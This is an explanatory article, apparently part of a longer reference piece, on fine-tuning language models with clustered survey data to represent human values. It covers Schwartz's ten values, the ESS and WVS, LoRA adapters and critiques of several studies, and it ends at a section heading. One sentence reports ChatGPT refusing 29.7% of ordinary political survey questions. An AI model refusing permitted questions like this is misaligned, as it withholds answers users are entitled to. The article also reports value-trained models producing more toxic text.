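# Fine-tuning a language model on clustered survey data to represent human values: methods, pitfalls and evaluation

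## Values surveys, clusters and fine-tuning in brief

A language model is a program that continues text by calculating how likely each possible next word is. Developers train such models on vast collections of writing and then train them further to follow instructions. Any values that show in a model's answers come from this training, and no particular public chose them. Surveys are another source of values. For more than forty years, social scientists have asked representative samples of people across the world what matters to them, and researchers now use the answers to train models to respond or act as a particular group would.

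The method has five steps. Researchers collect answers, nearly always from an existing survey. They group the respondents, often with an algorithm that puts people who answer alike into the same cluster. They write training examples from each cluster's answers, train a model on them, and test the result, ideally on questions that weren't in the training data. Suppose that 900 people in a sample of 10,000 rate safety and custom highly and novelty low. Their average scores form a value profile, which shows how important each value is to the group. The training examples might pair survey questions with the answers this group favours, and a test might ask the model about a new case, such as a choice between a secure job and an exciting one. One research team completed all five steps in 2023 with clusters of European respondents.

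### Values and opinions

Social scientists use "value" to mean something broader than an opinion. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. An opinion concerns a particular object, such as a tax, a war or the government's record on prices, while a value such as security bears on all three and on where to live. People also rank their values. Most people think success and kindness are both good, but they differ over which matters more when they conflict. Schwartz holds that such trade-offs guide behaviour. For instance, going to church may serve a person's tradition and conformity values at the expense of hedonism and self-direction.

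Inferring values from opinions is risky because one opinion can rest on several values and opinions change with events. Schwartz's examples come from a short, widely used set of questions by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they chose for their country. When other researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. Support for another of Inglehart's goals, giving people more say in government decisions, was usually associated with valuing self-direction and universalism, but in Israeli data the people who most wanted it valued conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz guessed that this was because conservative groups felt ignored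 by the government at the time.

This matters for training because a survey covers at most a few hundred questions, and users will ask the model many others. If a model has learned only that a group opposed some policy in 2018, it has little basis for predicting the group's view when the policy changes. Learning that the group ranks security above novelty would, at least in principle, help it make that prediction.

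### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from the needs of individuals, the demands of dealing with other people and the survival of groups. The table gives the goal of each value and an example of what a person described in the current European Social Survey questionnaire (2026) cares about.

| Value | Central goal | Example from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Forming one's own opinions |
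| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | New experiences of all sorts |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Being very successful |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Being wealthy |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | A state strong enough to defend its citizens |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Never breaking rules |
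| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Following family or religious traditions |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Helping those people |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Just treatment, even for strangers |

The values form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so a person can pursue achievement and power together. Values on opposite sides conflict. Power and achievement conflict with universalism and benevolence, while self-direction and stimulation conflict with security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism belongs partly with openness to change and partly with self-interest. Schwartz reports finding this structure in samples from 67 nations. People differ a great deal in which values they put first, but which values go together stays much the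 same. Developers can therefore use the circle to check a model, since one that rates stimulation and tradition equally high has a profile that few people share.

Schwartz and colleagues developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure the ten values without mentioning values. Respondents read short descriptions of people and judge how much each person is like them. One item from the current European version reads, "It is important to this person to develop their own opinions." The six possible answers run from "very much like me", coded as 1, to "not like me at all", coded as 6. Because a low number means a high priority, a researcher who forgets to reverse the scale will train a model on the opposite of what people said.

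The European Social Survey recently changed the wording of its values items. Its first eleven rounds used 21 items, mostly two sentences each, with separate versions for men and women. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, which has 20 items, nearly all a single sentence, in one gender-neutral version. The new items can yield scores for the original ten values or for a finer list of nineteen. Stimulation and hedonism now rest on one item each, so one careless answer can distort a respondent's score. Scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable. Sommer and colleagues expected the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but had no data yet to check this. In trial interviews with 21 people in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether they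 should answer as they were before the war or as they were now. The designers added the word "now" to the instructions.

### The surveys

The European Social Survey (ESS) has run every two years since the early 2000s and covers people aged 15 and over. Its *ESS Round 12 Survey Specification* (2024) called for the equivalent of at least 1,600 interviews in each country with two million or more eligible residents, and 860 in smaller ones, with fieldwork between September 2025 and May 2026. Half the respondents were to be interviewed, and half were to fill in the questionnaire themselves, online or on paper. Respondents answer the value items as well as questions about politics, trust, religion, immigration, climate change and their own wellbeing. Since the same people answer both kinds of question, researchers can train a model on a group's values and then test it on the group's opinions.

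The World Values Survey (WVS) is older and wider. It began in 1981 and has reached almost 120 societies, with a new wave about every five years. The seventh wave surveyed more than 80,000 adults aged 18 and over in 64 countries and societies (World Values Survey, 2024). About 84% of the interviews were face to face. The organisers later added India and Uzbekistan, and a file combining WVS data with data from a sister project, the European Values Study, holds over 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions (European Values Study, 2024). An eighth wave started in January 2024, with more than 80 countries planned (World Values Survey, 2025).

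WVS interviewers ask respondents how important family, work and religion are in their lives, which qualities children should learn at home, whom they would not want as neighbours, and whether divorce, tax cheating or the death penalty can be justified. Inglehart, who founded the survey, wrote the questions that Schwartz criticised. By Schwartz's definition, much of the WVS measures attitudes, so a model trained on it learns positions on particular subjects along with any underlying values.

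That is even more true of American opinion panels. The best known is the American Trends Panel, run by the Pew Research Center. Pew recruits its roughly 10,000 US adults mainly by drawing home addresses at random, and surveys them online several times a year on subjects such as guns, science and immigration. OpinionQA and SubPOP, two collections of survey questions for language model research, draw on this panel. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, list both among the resources for comparing a model with demographic groups. They add a caution that applies to all such data: a label like "women over 65" identifies whom to ask but does not explain why any one of them holds her views.

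### Fine-tuning, adapters and prompting

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn input text into probabilities for the next word. The original training compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples pair the item about following traditions with "very much like me", the probability of that answer rises. Some methods use the group's answer distribution, the share of people who chose each answer, as the target.

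Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power and produces a complete new copy of the model. Training an adapter avoids both. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trained correction to them. A layer that multiplied its input by a grid of weights $W$ now multiplies it by $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow grid and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many. A team with twelve clusters can store one model and twelve small adapter files, and load the adapter for whichever cluster it needs.

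Prompting with a group description requires no training. Before asking the question, the user tells the model whose answers to give, such as those of a retired farmer in rural Poland who cares about tradition and safety. This takes almost no effort and is the obvious baseline for a fine-tuned model to beat. However, the model can draw only on what it already associates with the description, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that it can respond to a demographic prompt with stereotypes. Fine-tuning trains the model on the survey answers that members of the group actually gave.

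An early sign that little data might be enough came in 2021, when Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on just 80 questions with answers written to reflect chosen values. In their paper, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, raters who did not know which model had written each text found that the fine-tuned models fitted those values better, with the largest improvement in the largest model. That model's accuracy stayed within 1% of its earlier level on most tests of general ability. Solaiman and Dennison chose the values themselves, drawing on US and international human rights law, and acknowledged that this was one cultural lens, whereas survey-based work takes the values from respondents.

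### What "represent" can mean

Researchers who want a model to represent people's values may have quite different results in mind. Sorensen (2025) gives three definitions of a pluralistic model in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, and Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

A model with *steerable* pluralism answers from a stated point of view when asked. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority throughout. A model with *distributional* pluralism gives each answer about as often as people in the group do. If half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in about those shares when asked many times. That is, $P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$, where $P_M$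 is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ for group $g$, and $P_H$ is the proportion of people in the group who gave that answer. *Overton* pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of acceptable political positions, calls for presenting the range of reasonable views, so one reply would lay out all three positions. A model might also act on the values itself without being asked to speak for a group, which none of these definitions covers. If asked only to draft the street plan, it would include the exemptions because it gives weight to the people who need them.

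Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the whole population at 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A reply that lists every position does not show how common each one is. A model that always gives a cluster's most popular answer follows the instruction to speak for that cluster, but leaves out everyone in it who disagreed.

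It is harder to judge whether a model acts on the values it reports. Schwartz considered the same problem in people, who might pay lip service to values they do not live by, and cited studies linking PVQ-style priorities to voting, consumer purchases and doctors' choice of specialty. Those studies were of people, and a model may learn to answer "very much like me" to the item on security yet still give the same investment advice as before, so its conduct has to be tested separately.

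Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Some researchers want to simulate respondents, for instance to test a questionnaire or to estimate how a group would answer a new question. Their model has to give each answer, including the unpleasant ones, as often as the group does. Others want to shape an assistant that advises people and carries out tasks in keeping with a group's values, and for them consistent behavior matters more than matching percentages. For example, WVS interviewers ask whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife. A simulation has to reproduce the share of respondents who say it is. An assistant's developers would not want it to express that view at the same rate, so they have to decide which of a group's answers it should adopt.

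## A complete case: models trained on clusters of European respondents

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) completed all five steps in *From Values to Opinions*. They started from the problem that large surveys cost too much to repeat for every new question. They reasoned that people hold only a few core values, which shape their opinions and are easier for researchers to collect than opinions on every issue. A language model trained on a group's values might then predict what the group thinks and does without another survey. They called their training procedure the Value Injection Method. Because they wanted to simulate real groups, they judged each model mainly by how closely its answers matched the group's survey data.

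### From 54,763 people to 128 targets

Kang and colleagues took the ESS answers of 54,763 people in 28 countries and computed each person's ten value scores from the PVQ items, on a scale from 1 to 6. They treated each person's scores as a point in ten-dimensional space and grouped the points with k-means. This algorithm starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They chose 100 clusters because a graph of the results bent at about that number. The clusters held about 550 people on average, and the mean of each cluster became a target value profile. Adding the 28 country means made 128 targets in total.

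For each target, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from early 2023 that is very small and weak by current standards. Training took five passes through the data and needed only one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

The respondents' only contribution to the training was those ten averages per group. The text came from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of arguments about public issues. Each argument has a conclusion (for instance, that schools should abandon uniforms), a stance for or against it, a premise that gives the reason, and labels for the values the premise expresses. Kang and colleagues trained on 80% of the arguments and kept the rest for validation and testing. No respondent had seen any of these arguments, so the team needed rules for deciding how each group would judge them.

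### Two training tasks

In the argument generation task, the model reads a conclusion and learns to produce a stance and a premise. The training text begins "I would say" if the group would plausibly make the argument and "I would not say" if it wouldn't. To decide, a program looks up the group's score for every value that the argument expresses and takes the lowest. The label is "I would say" when

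$$\min_{z \in V_a} v_z \ge 3,$$

where $V_a$ is the set of values in argument $a$ and $v_z$ is the group's score for value $z$. The idea is that the least important value in an argument limits how willing a person is to make it.

Kang and colleagues give the profile of one group: tradition 4.2, stimulation 3.4, security 3.1, conformity 2.9, power 2.8, hedonism 2.7, universalism 2.7, achievement 2.3, benevolence 2.1 and self-direction 2.1. The table shows the rule applied to three arguments from the collection and one invented for illustration.

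| Argument | Values expressed | Lowest score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon school uniforms, because many parents can't afford them | Security | 3.1 | I would say |
| Keep the Olympic Games, because they strengthen friendship between nations | Benevolence, universalism | 2.1 | I would not say |
| Adopt gender-neutral language, because it avoids giving offence | Conformity, universalism | 2.7 | I would not say |
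| Keep the village festival, because it is an old custom and each family celebrates in its own way (invented) | Tradition, self-direction | 2.1 | I would not say |

Tradition is this group's highest value, yet the model learns that the group would not defend the festival, because self-direction scores only 2.1. The rule treats a score of 3.1 the same as a score of 6, so the training labels reflect only that the group accepts three values and rejects seven. It also ignores which side an argument takes, so if one argument for uniforms and another against them both appeal to security alone, the model learns to make both.

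The question answering task keeps more detail. The model receives a complete argument and chooses how well it describes "you" from the PVQ's six answers, numbered here so that 6 means "very much like me". The training answer names one of the argument's values, states how important it is, and ends with the number. The score for tradition is 4.2, which is not one of the options, so the program rounds it at random, using the fraction as the probability of rounding up. A tradition question therefore gets the answer 4 with 80% probability and 5 with 20%, which averages $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 4.2$.

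An argument with two values produces two training examples. For the festival, the training data contains the same question twice, once with an answer of 4 or 5 that cites tradition and once with an answer of 2 or 3 that cites self-direction. The question doesn't indicate which answer to give, and neither training task shows the model how the group would settle such a conflict.

Kang and colleagues trained one version of the model on each task alone and a full version on both, adding the two prediction errors together.

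### A scale that may run backwards

The printed profile also seems inconsistent with Kang and colleagues' description of the scale, in which a 6 marks a very important value. The raw ESS codes give important values low numbers, and the printed numbers look unreversed. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the questionnaire, recommends reversing the codes before computing scores.

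In GESIS's figures for the 2012 round, which had more than 54,000 respondents, the European average for benevolence after reversal is about 5.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The group above scores 2.1 on benevolence. A second printed profile scores 1.5 on benevolence and 5.0 on power. A benevolence score of 1.5 is about four standard deviations below the average, and far too few Europeans answer that way to fill a cluster of 500. If the team didn't reverse the raw codes, reversing them makes both groups ordinary. The second group then scores 5.5 on benevolence and 2.0 on power. The first group scores highest on benevolence and self-direction, at 4.9 each, and lowest on tradition, at 2.8, so the model meant to represent traditionalists would have learned from people who care least about tradition.

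This is an inference from two printed profiles and published averages, and the team may have reversed the codes elsewhere. The direction of the scale also affects the training labels. After reversal, the European averages for all ten values are above 3.5, so an average group would accept every argument in the collection. With the raw codes, it would accept only arguments that express stimulation, power or both.

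### The survey test and the human judges

Three of the four tests use the same error measure. Kang and colleagues rescaled the model's scores and the target scores to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the squared differences, so zero is a perfect match. The square root of the error gives the size of a typical miss. On the PVQ's six-point scale, an error of 0.034 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.9 points, and 0.146 to about 1.9 points.

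The comparison models were all prompted rather than trained. LLaMA-7B was tested with a short prompt to play a person with the ten scores, and with a long prompt that added a definition of each value and an explanation of the scale. ChatGPT (May 2023 version) also received the long prompt. The table gives the errors on the three numerical tests.

| Model | PVQ | Everyday behaviour | ESS opinions |
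|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, short prompt | 0.196 | 0.104 | 0.221 |
| LLaMA-7B, long prompt | 0.189 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, long prompt | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| Trained on argument generation only | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| Trained on question answering only | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Trained on both tasks | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.099 |

For the PVQ test, each model filled in a 40-item version of the questionnaire, and the team computed a value profile from its answers. Averaged over the 128 targets, the full version did much better than any prompted model. But the test uses the same instructions and six numbered answers as the question answering task, and differs only in presenting a portrait of a person instead of an argument. Training on arguments alone gave an error of 0.182, hardly better than prompting the same base model. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at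 giving the right number in the right format. The model did have to recognise which value a new statement expressed, which is a modest achievement.

The free-writing test differed more from the training format. For 40 of the 128 targets, Kang and colleagues picked two conclusions each from the arguments they had set aside. Three annotators, from a pool of ten graduate students who had studied Schwartz's theory, compared pairs of arguments, one from a trained model and one from LLaMA-7B with the long prompt. They chose the argument that better reflected the target profile or answered "I don't know". The full version won the largest share of its comparisons. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

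The printed examples show why they sometimes differed. The prompted model and the full version both agreed that assisted suicide should be a crime, the first because killing someone is not a good idea and the second because taking another person's life is against the law. Kang and colleagues count the appeal to law as a sign of the group's high tradition score, but it could as easily be called conformity, on which the same group scored 2.9. For another group, whose top value was power, at 5.0, the full version defended sex selection as "a natural right of every individual". Kang and colleagues judged that this expressed stimulation and that the prompted model's argument, about preventing a gender imbalance, was closer to power. Neither link is obvious, so a preference between two such arguments is weak evidence of whose values they express.

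### Everyday behaviour and opinions

For the behaviour test, Kang and colleagues drew 500 everyday scenarios from a dataset called ValueNet, 50 for each value. In half of each set the action supports the value, and in the other half it opposes it. They had the model answer whether it would act the same way, counted how often its answers supported the value, and compared that share with the group's rescaled score. A tradition score of 4.2 becomes $(4.2 - 1)/5 = 0.64$, so the answers of a model that matched the group exactly would support tradition in 32 of the 50 scenarios.

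Nobody observed what the respondents did. The "correct" answer is calculated from their value score, on the assumption that people who rate tradition at 4.2 act traditionally in 64% of the dataset's scenarios, whatever those scenarios are. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, going on a trip without a best friend after planning it together counts as an action against hedonism, though it seems to bear more on loyalty. A low error on this test is useful evidence that the model applies the profile consistently in another format, but it doesn't show that the model predicts human behaviour.

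Even so, training barely reduced the error, which was 0.071 for the full version and 0.073 for the same base model with the long prompt. The improvement was statistically significant only for achievement and self-direction, and the prompted model had lower error on benevolence, hedonism, power and tradition.

The opinion test is the best of the four because it compares the models' answers with real people's answers that were not used in training. Kang and colleagues asked the models 123 other ESS questions, on media and social trust, wellbeing, politics and democracy, and compared their answers with the target group's. The full version averaged 0.099 and the base model with the long prompt 0.137. Giving the prompted models example answers mostly made them worse, although the best prompted result, 0.133, came from LLaMA-7B with five examples and an instruction to reason in steps.

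Errors varied widely by subject. The full version succeeded most clearly on wellbeing, where its error was 0.059 against 0.115 for the long prompt. On democracy its error was 0.140, worse than the prompted base model's 0.072, while the version trained only on question answering had an error of 0.052. That simpler version matched the full one on average, so adding the argument task didn't improve opinion prediction overall and made it worse on democracy. ChatGPT had the lowest error on politics, 0.106, but that figure excludes the 29.7% of politics questions it refused to answer.

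If the value scores are reversed, this test is affected most. The PVQ and behaviour tests would not reveal the reversal, because they compare the model with the same numbers that shaped its training. In this test, the model would be predicting real people's opinions from nearly the opposite of their values. The lower error could then reflect something other than the values, such as learning to give moderate numbers in the expected format.

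### The missing baseline

None of the comparison models predicts the European average for everyone, regardless of group. This is the simplest baseline, and a method that has learned how groups differ should beat it.

GESIS's figures give a rough estimate of the error on the PVQ test if every target received the average profile. The squared error for each value would be the squared distance between the target and the average, divided by 25 because the scale is five points long. For individual respondents, the mean squared distance is the variance. The standard deviations of the ten values range from 0.79 to 1.22, and their squares average about 1.11, so the error is $1.11 / 25 \approx 0.044$. This is close to an upper limit, since cluster means vary less than individuals do and country means vary less still.

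So a single set of answers for all of Europe would have beaten every prompted model on the PVQ by a wide margin. It might also have beaten the full version, because the true figure for the 128 targets may well be below 0.034. The same limit applies to the behaviour test, which uses the same ten scores as targets. A program that sided with each value at the average European rate for every group would score about 0.044 or better, and no model in the table came close to that.

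The same calculation isn't possible for the opinion test, but an error of 0.099 corresponds to a typical miss of about three points on a scale from 0 to 10. For the European average to be as inaccurate, the groups' answers would typically have to lie about three points from it. Clusters based on values are unlikely to differ so much. In GESIS's data, no value has a correlation stronger than 0.12 with willingness to accept immigrants, so any one value accounts for less than 1.5% of the variation between people on that subject. The full version was therefore probably less accurate than the average here too. It did predict opinions better overall than the prompted models, but their predictions were poor.

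Groups ranged from 511 to 2,616 members, and errors were commonly low in the large ones and sometimes high in the small ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that a single member has more influence in a small group, but one person among 511 can shift an average by at most 0.01 points. It is more likely that small clusters are far from the European average and that the models' answers stayed too close to the middle.

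Even a perfect score would not show that the model had learned how much the members of a cluster disagree, because each cluster enters the training as its mean. Random rounding adds some variation to the training answers, but a mean score of 4.2 always yields a mixture of 4s and 5s, whether the members nearly all agreed or were deeply divided. Kang and colleagues list other limitations, including the fixed threshold of 3, which may not suit every profile. They also say that they worked with groups because they lacked value data on individuals, although the ESS files from which they computed their clusters contain a record for each respondent.

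### Later changes to the method

Two years later, *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, used those individual records again. It applied the Value Injection Method to Llama-2 7B with 154 targets. Fourteen were artificial extremes, in which one value or one family of related values scored 6 and everything else scored 1. The other 140 were the real ESS profiles most similar to those extremes. The trained models had a PVQ error of 0.076, compared with 0.108 for prompting. This is better evidence that the training changes a model's profile, because a model that answered like the average European would match such unusual targets poorly.

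The training also made the models more likely to produce toxic text. When Choi and colleagues gave the models openings that invite offensive text, the chance of a toxic continuation was 30.9%, compared with 17.0% for the model without this training. Choi and colleagues attribute the increase to the values themselves, because the models write in keeping with the profile they have learned, and some profiles favour harmful answers. The training arguments were not the cause, as an automatic classifier flagged only five of more than 8,000 as even possibly toxic.

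Other researchers changed parts of this design. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained models on ratings of value statements, then tested their moral judgments and their choices in a game. They also included a control that the 2023 work lacked, a model trained in the same way on unchanged ratings. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, studied ways to measure how strongly free text expresses a value, which the graduate students had judged by eye. When several language models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they often disagreed even on whether a text supported or opposed a value. Asking them to rank the texts against one another cut the rate of these disagreements from 48% to 29%.

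Interest in using models without fine-tuning has also revived. *Model vs. User* (2026) argues that fine-tuning "fixes the profile at training time", so a developer who wants a different profile has to train again. It therefore favours adjusting values during use. Prompting is now a more serious alternative to fine-tuning than it was for LLaMA-7B. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that models with values in their prompts give questionnaire answers in line with human data, though the exact wording of the prompt may matter a great deal. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) use prompts to avoid representing a population by a single mean. They sample many value profiles from the population, have a model answer once for each, and combine the answers.

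## Grouping people by their answers, by country or by demographics

Kang and colleagues trained models for 100 clusters of people who gave similar answers, and for 28 countries. People in the same country may agree on little. Researchers can also group people by demographics, such as age, education, religion and income, alone or in combination.

Grouping people by country or demographics has practical advantages over grouping them by their answers. Researchers can use census counts to correct a sample, for example by giving each graduate less weight if it contains too many, and developers can place a new user in a group from a few facts. A census doesn't count clusters such as people who rank security above novelty, so researchers have to estimate a cluster's size from a weighted survey. A new person also has to answer questions before anyone can place them in a cluster. However, members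 of a cluster agree more with one another, at least on the questions that formed it.

### How much country and demographics explain

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes a dispute among social scientists about how far people's values depend on their country. Some researchers, including Schwartz, argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Others see nations as cultural units that influence values more than demographic differences within them do.

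Wightman and colleagues studied how this affects language models. They asked ten commercial models 47 questions from the eleventh ESS round and compared the answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. For each model, they gave every respondent a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical answers. They then tested how well other facts about the respondents predicted these scores.

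On the questions that all the models answered, country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income, religion and time spent online, together explained about as much as country. Country and characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

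These percentages describe how close people are to a model rather than to one another, so two respondents who differ from the model in opposite directions can receive the same score while disagreeing about everything. The choice of questions also matters. On the 21 PVQ items alone, country explained much less than on the full set for six of the ten models, and much less than personal characteristics did. The full set also covers subjects such as climate change, gay rights and European unification, where Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers may reflect a country's politics and media. Country is therefore a weaker basis for grouping people by Schwartz values than for grouping them by attitudes.

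Demographics explain little of the difference between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to match the whole survey's demographics, the countries remained almost as far apart as before. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. They also found that a method that can detect the effects of combinations of characteristics, such as being both young and religious, was hardly more accurate than one that simply adds up the effect of each characteristic. This suggests that narrow combinations of traits are unlikely to reveal distinct groups, at least in Europe and on this measure.

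A group label is also of limited use if the model can't predict what the group thinks. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used WVS data from Singapore to test whether models could predict the most common answer in each demographic subgroup. GPT-4.1, by now an old model, was right 57.4% of the time. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions derived from the WVS. Mentioning a country often changed their answers substantially, but not always towards the answers people there had given.

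### Keeping only the demographic groups that agree

Researchers can make demographic groups narrower and discard those whose members still disagree. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *DVMap* with WVS respondents from ten countries. They described each person by 11 attributes: country, sex, age band, marital status, whether the person has children, income bracket, occupation, type of employer, education, religion and language. They then compared how people with identical descriptions answered 16 questions on subjects such as the importance of family, trust in the police and whether men make better political leaders.

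They measured disagreement by Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group that chose answer $k$. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, and about 1.1 when people divide evenly among three answers. For the United States as a whole, it exceeded 1.0 on nearly half the survey questions. Zhu and colleagues kept a description for a given question only if its entropy was exactly 0, which left 56,152 training and test examples.

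Most of the groups that passed the filter for agreement contain only one person. Only 32.8% of the examples came from people who shared all 11 attributes with someone else, and the filter removed 9.2% for disagreement. If both figures are shares of the same total, about three quarters of the remaining examples come from groups with a single respondent, who could not have disagreed with anyone.

The filter also tends to discard the groups with the most evidence. Suppose that 70% of people with a given description would answer yes to a question and 30% would answer no. Two of them would give the same answer 58% of the time, so a group of two would probably stay in the data. Ten of them would all agree less than 3% of the time. Common kinds of people are therefore the most likely to disappear from the data, while a respondent whose combination of traits nobody else shares always stays. The loss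 is probably greatest on divisive questions, because groups are less often unanimous on them.

Zhu and colleagues trained models to reason about how a person's attributes relate to each possible answer, and rewarded them only when the final answer was right. Their version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 48.6% accuracy on people whose descriptions were not in the training data. Without this training, GPT-4o reached 48.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 45.1%. In eight countries absent from the training data, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points over the original Qwen3-8B, so the models learned something about how demographics relate to answers that carried over to new places.

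The case for discarding disagreement is weaker. With a smaller model, Zhu and colleagues got 47.9% accuracy using the strict filter and 46.5% when they kept the divided groups and trained on their majority answer. But the test examples also came from the filtered data, so the test left out the people the strict version is least equipped to represent. Accuracy also fell sharply as questions became more divisive, with a correlation of −0.857 between entropy and accuracy. The training data never pairs a description with two different answers to the same question, so the resulting model is poorly suited to simulating a population.

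### Groups formed from answers

Grouping people by their answers is difficult when no one has answered all the questions. OpinionQA, for example, combines 15 American Trends Panel surveys, with 18,339 participants and 1,476 questions, and two participants may have answered few or none of the same questions. *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with collaborative filtering, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. It can estimate how a person would answer a question they never saw, using the answers of people who responded similarly to other questions.

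Li and colleagues first converted the answers to numbers from 0 to 1. "Worry a lot" became 0, "worry a little" 0.5 and "not worry at all" 1. They then gave every person $i$ a list of 16 numbers, $u_i$, and every question $j$ another list, $q_j$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted answer. The lists start out arbitrary, and the computer adjusts them to minimise

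$$\sum_{(i,j)} (u_i \cdot q_j - r_{ij})^2,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is person $i$'s actual answer and the sum covers only the answers that exist. With two numbers in each list instead of 16, a person at (0.8, 0.2) and a question at (0.9, 0.4) would give $0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80$, which is closer to "not worry at all" than to "worry a little". People who tend to answer alike end up with similar lists, even if they took different surveys.

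Li and colleagues then used k-means, the same algorithm as Kang and colleagues, to group the lists into six clusters, and called the centre of each cluster a "data-driven persona". To steer a language model without changing its weights, they trained a small separate network that turns a person's 16 numbers into extra input, which the language model processes before the question. They trained the network on individuals' answers, but it can also take the centre of a cluster as input, and the language model then answers as a typical member would. One network therefore works for every cluster, whereas Kang and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each.

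Li and colleagues report improvements of 57% to 77% over the best prompted models. They compared a trained system that has a separate list of numbers for each person with untrained models given only a demographic description or a few earlier answers, so the improvements are weak evidence about grouping. A fairer comparison keeps the trained system and replaces each person's numbers with their group's average. The table shows how often the system then correctly predicted individuals' answers to questions left out of training. Each range covers four small language models, all now outdated.

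| What represents each person | Number of groups | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 7 | 51.1–53.4% |
| Political party | 6 | 52.9–55.7% |
| Religion and party combined | 96 | 55.3–56.5% |
| Clusters | 6 | 54.2–55.8% |
| Clusters | 10 | 56.7–57.1% |
| Clusters | 50 | 58.7–59.9% |
| The person's own numbers | none | 60.0–61.8% |

Six clusters were more accurate than six party groups by 0.13 to 1.37 percentage points. Li and colleagues write that clusters also beat combinations of demographic traits, but in their own figures all three combinations they tried, with 42 to 96 groups, beat six clusters in every model. Larger numbers of clusters give stronger evidence, since just ten beat the 96 combinations of religion and party. Accuracy was above 51% even when people were grouped by race, so most of it probably comes from knowing how Americans in general answer each question.

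Political party was the best single trait for grouping people. Unlike most demographic traits, it isn't recorded in the census, and people can change it. They also choose a party partly because of the opinions the survey asks about, so grouping people by party partly groups them by their answers.

One of the six clusters may be an artifact rather than a group of like-minded people. In all nine examples that Li and colleagues print, the most common answer in cluster 1 is the strongest one, always at the same end of the scale. About 99% of its members apparently want allowing more immigrants to be a top priority, 96% think that reducing illegal immigration would do a great deal against inequality, and 95% call owning a gun very important to their identity. Few real Americans hold all these views. The members may have ticked the first option every time, or the method may have learned little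 about them, because a person whose 16 numbers are all close to zero gets a predicted answer near 0, the code for the first option. Developers should check a cluster's answers before they train a model to represent it.

### Groups described in words

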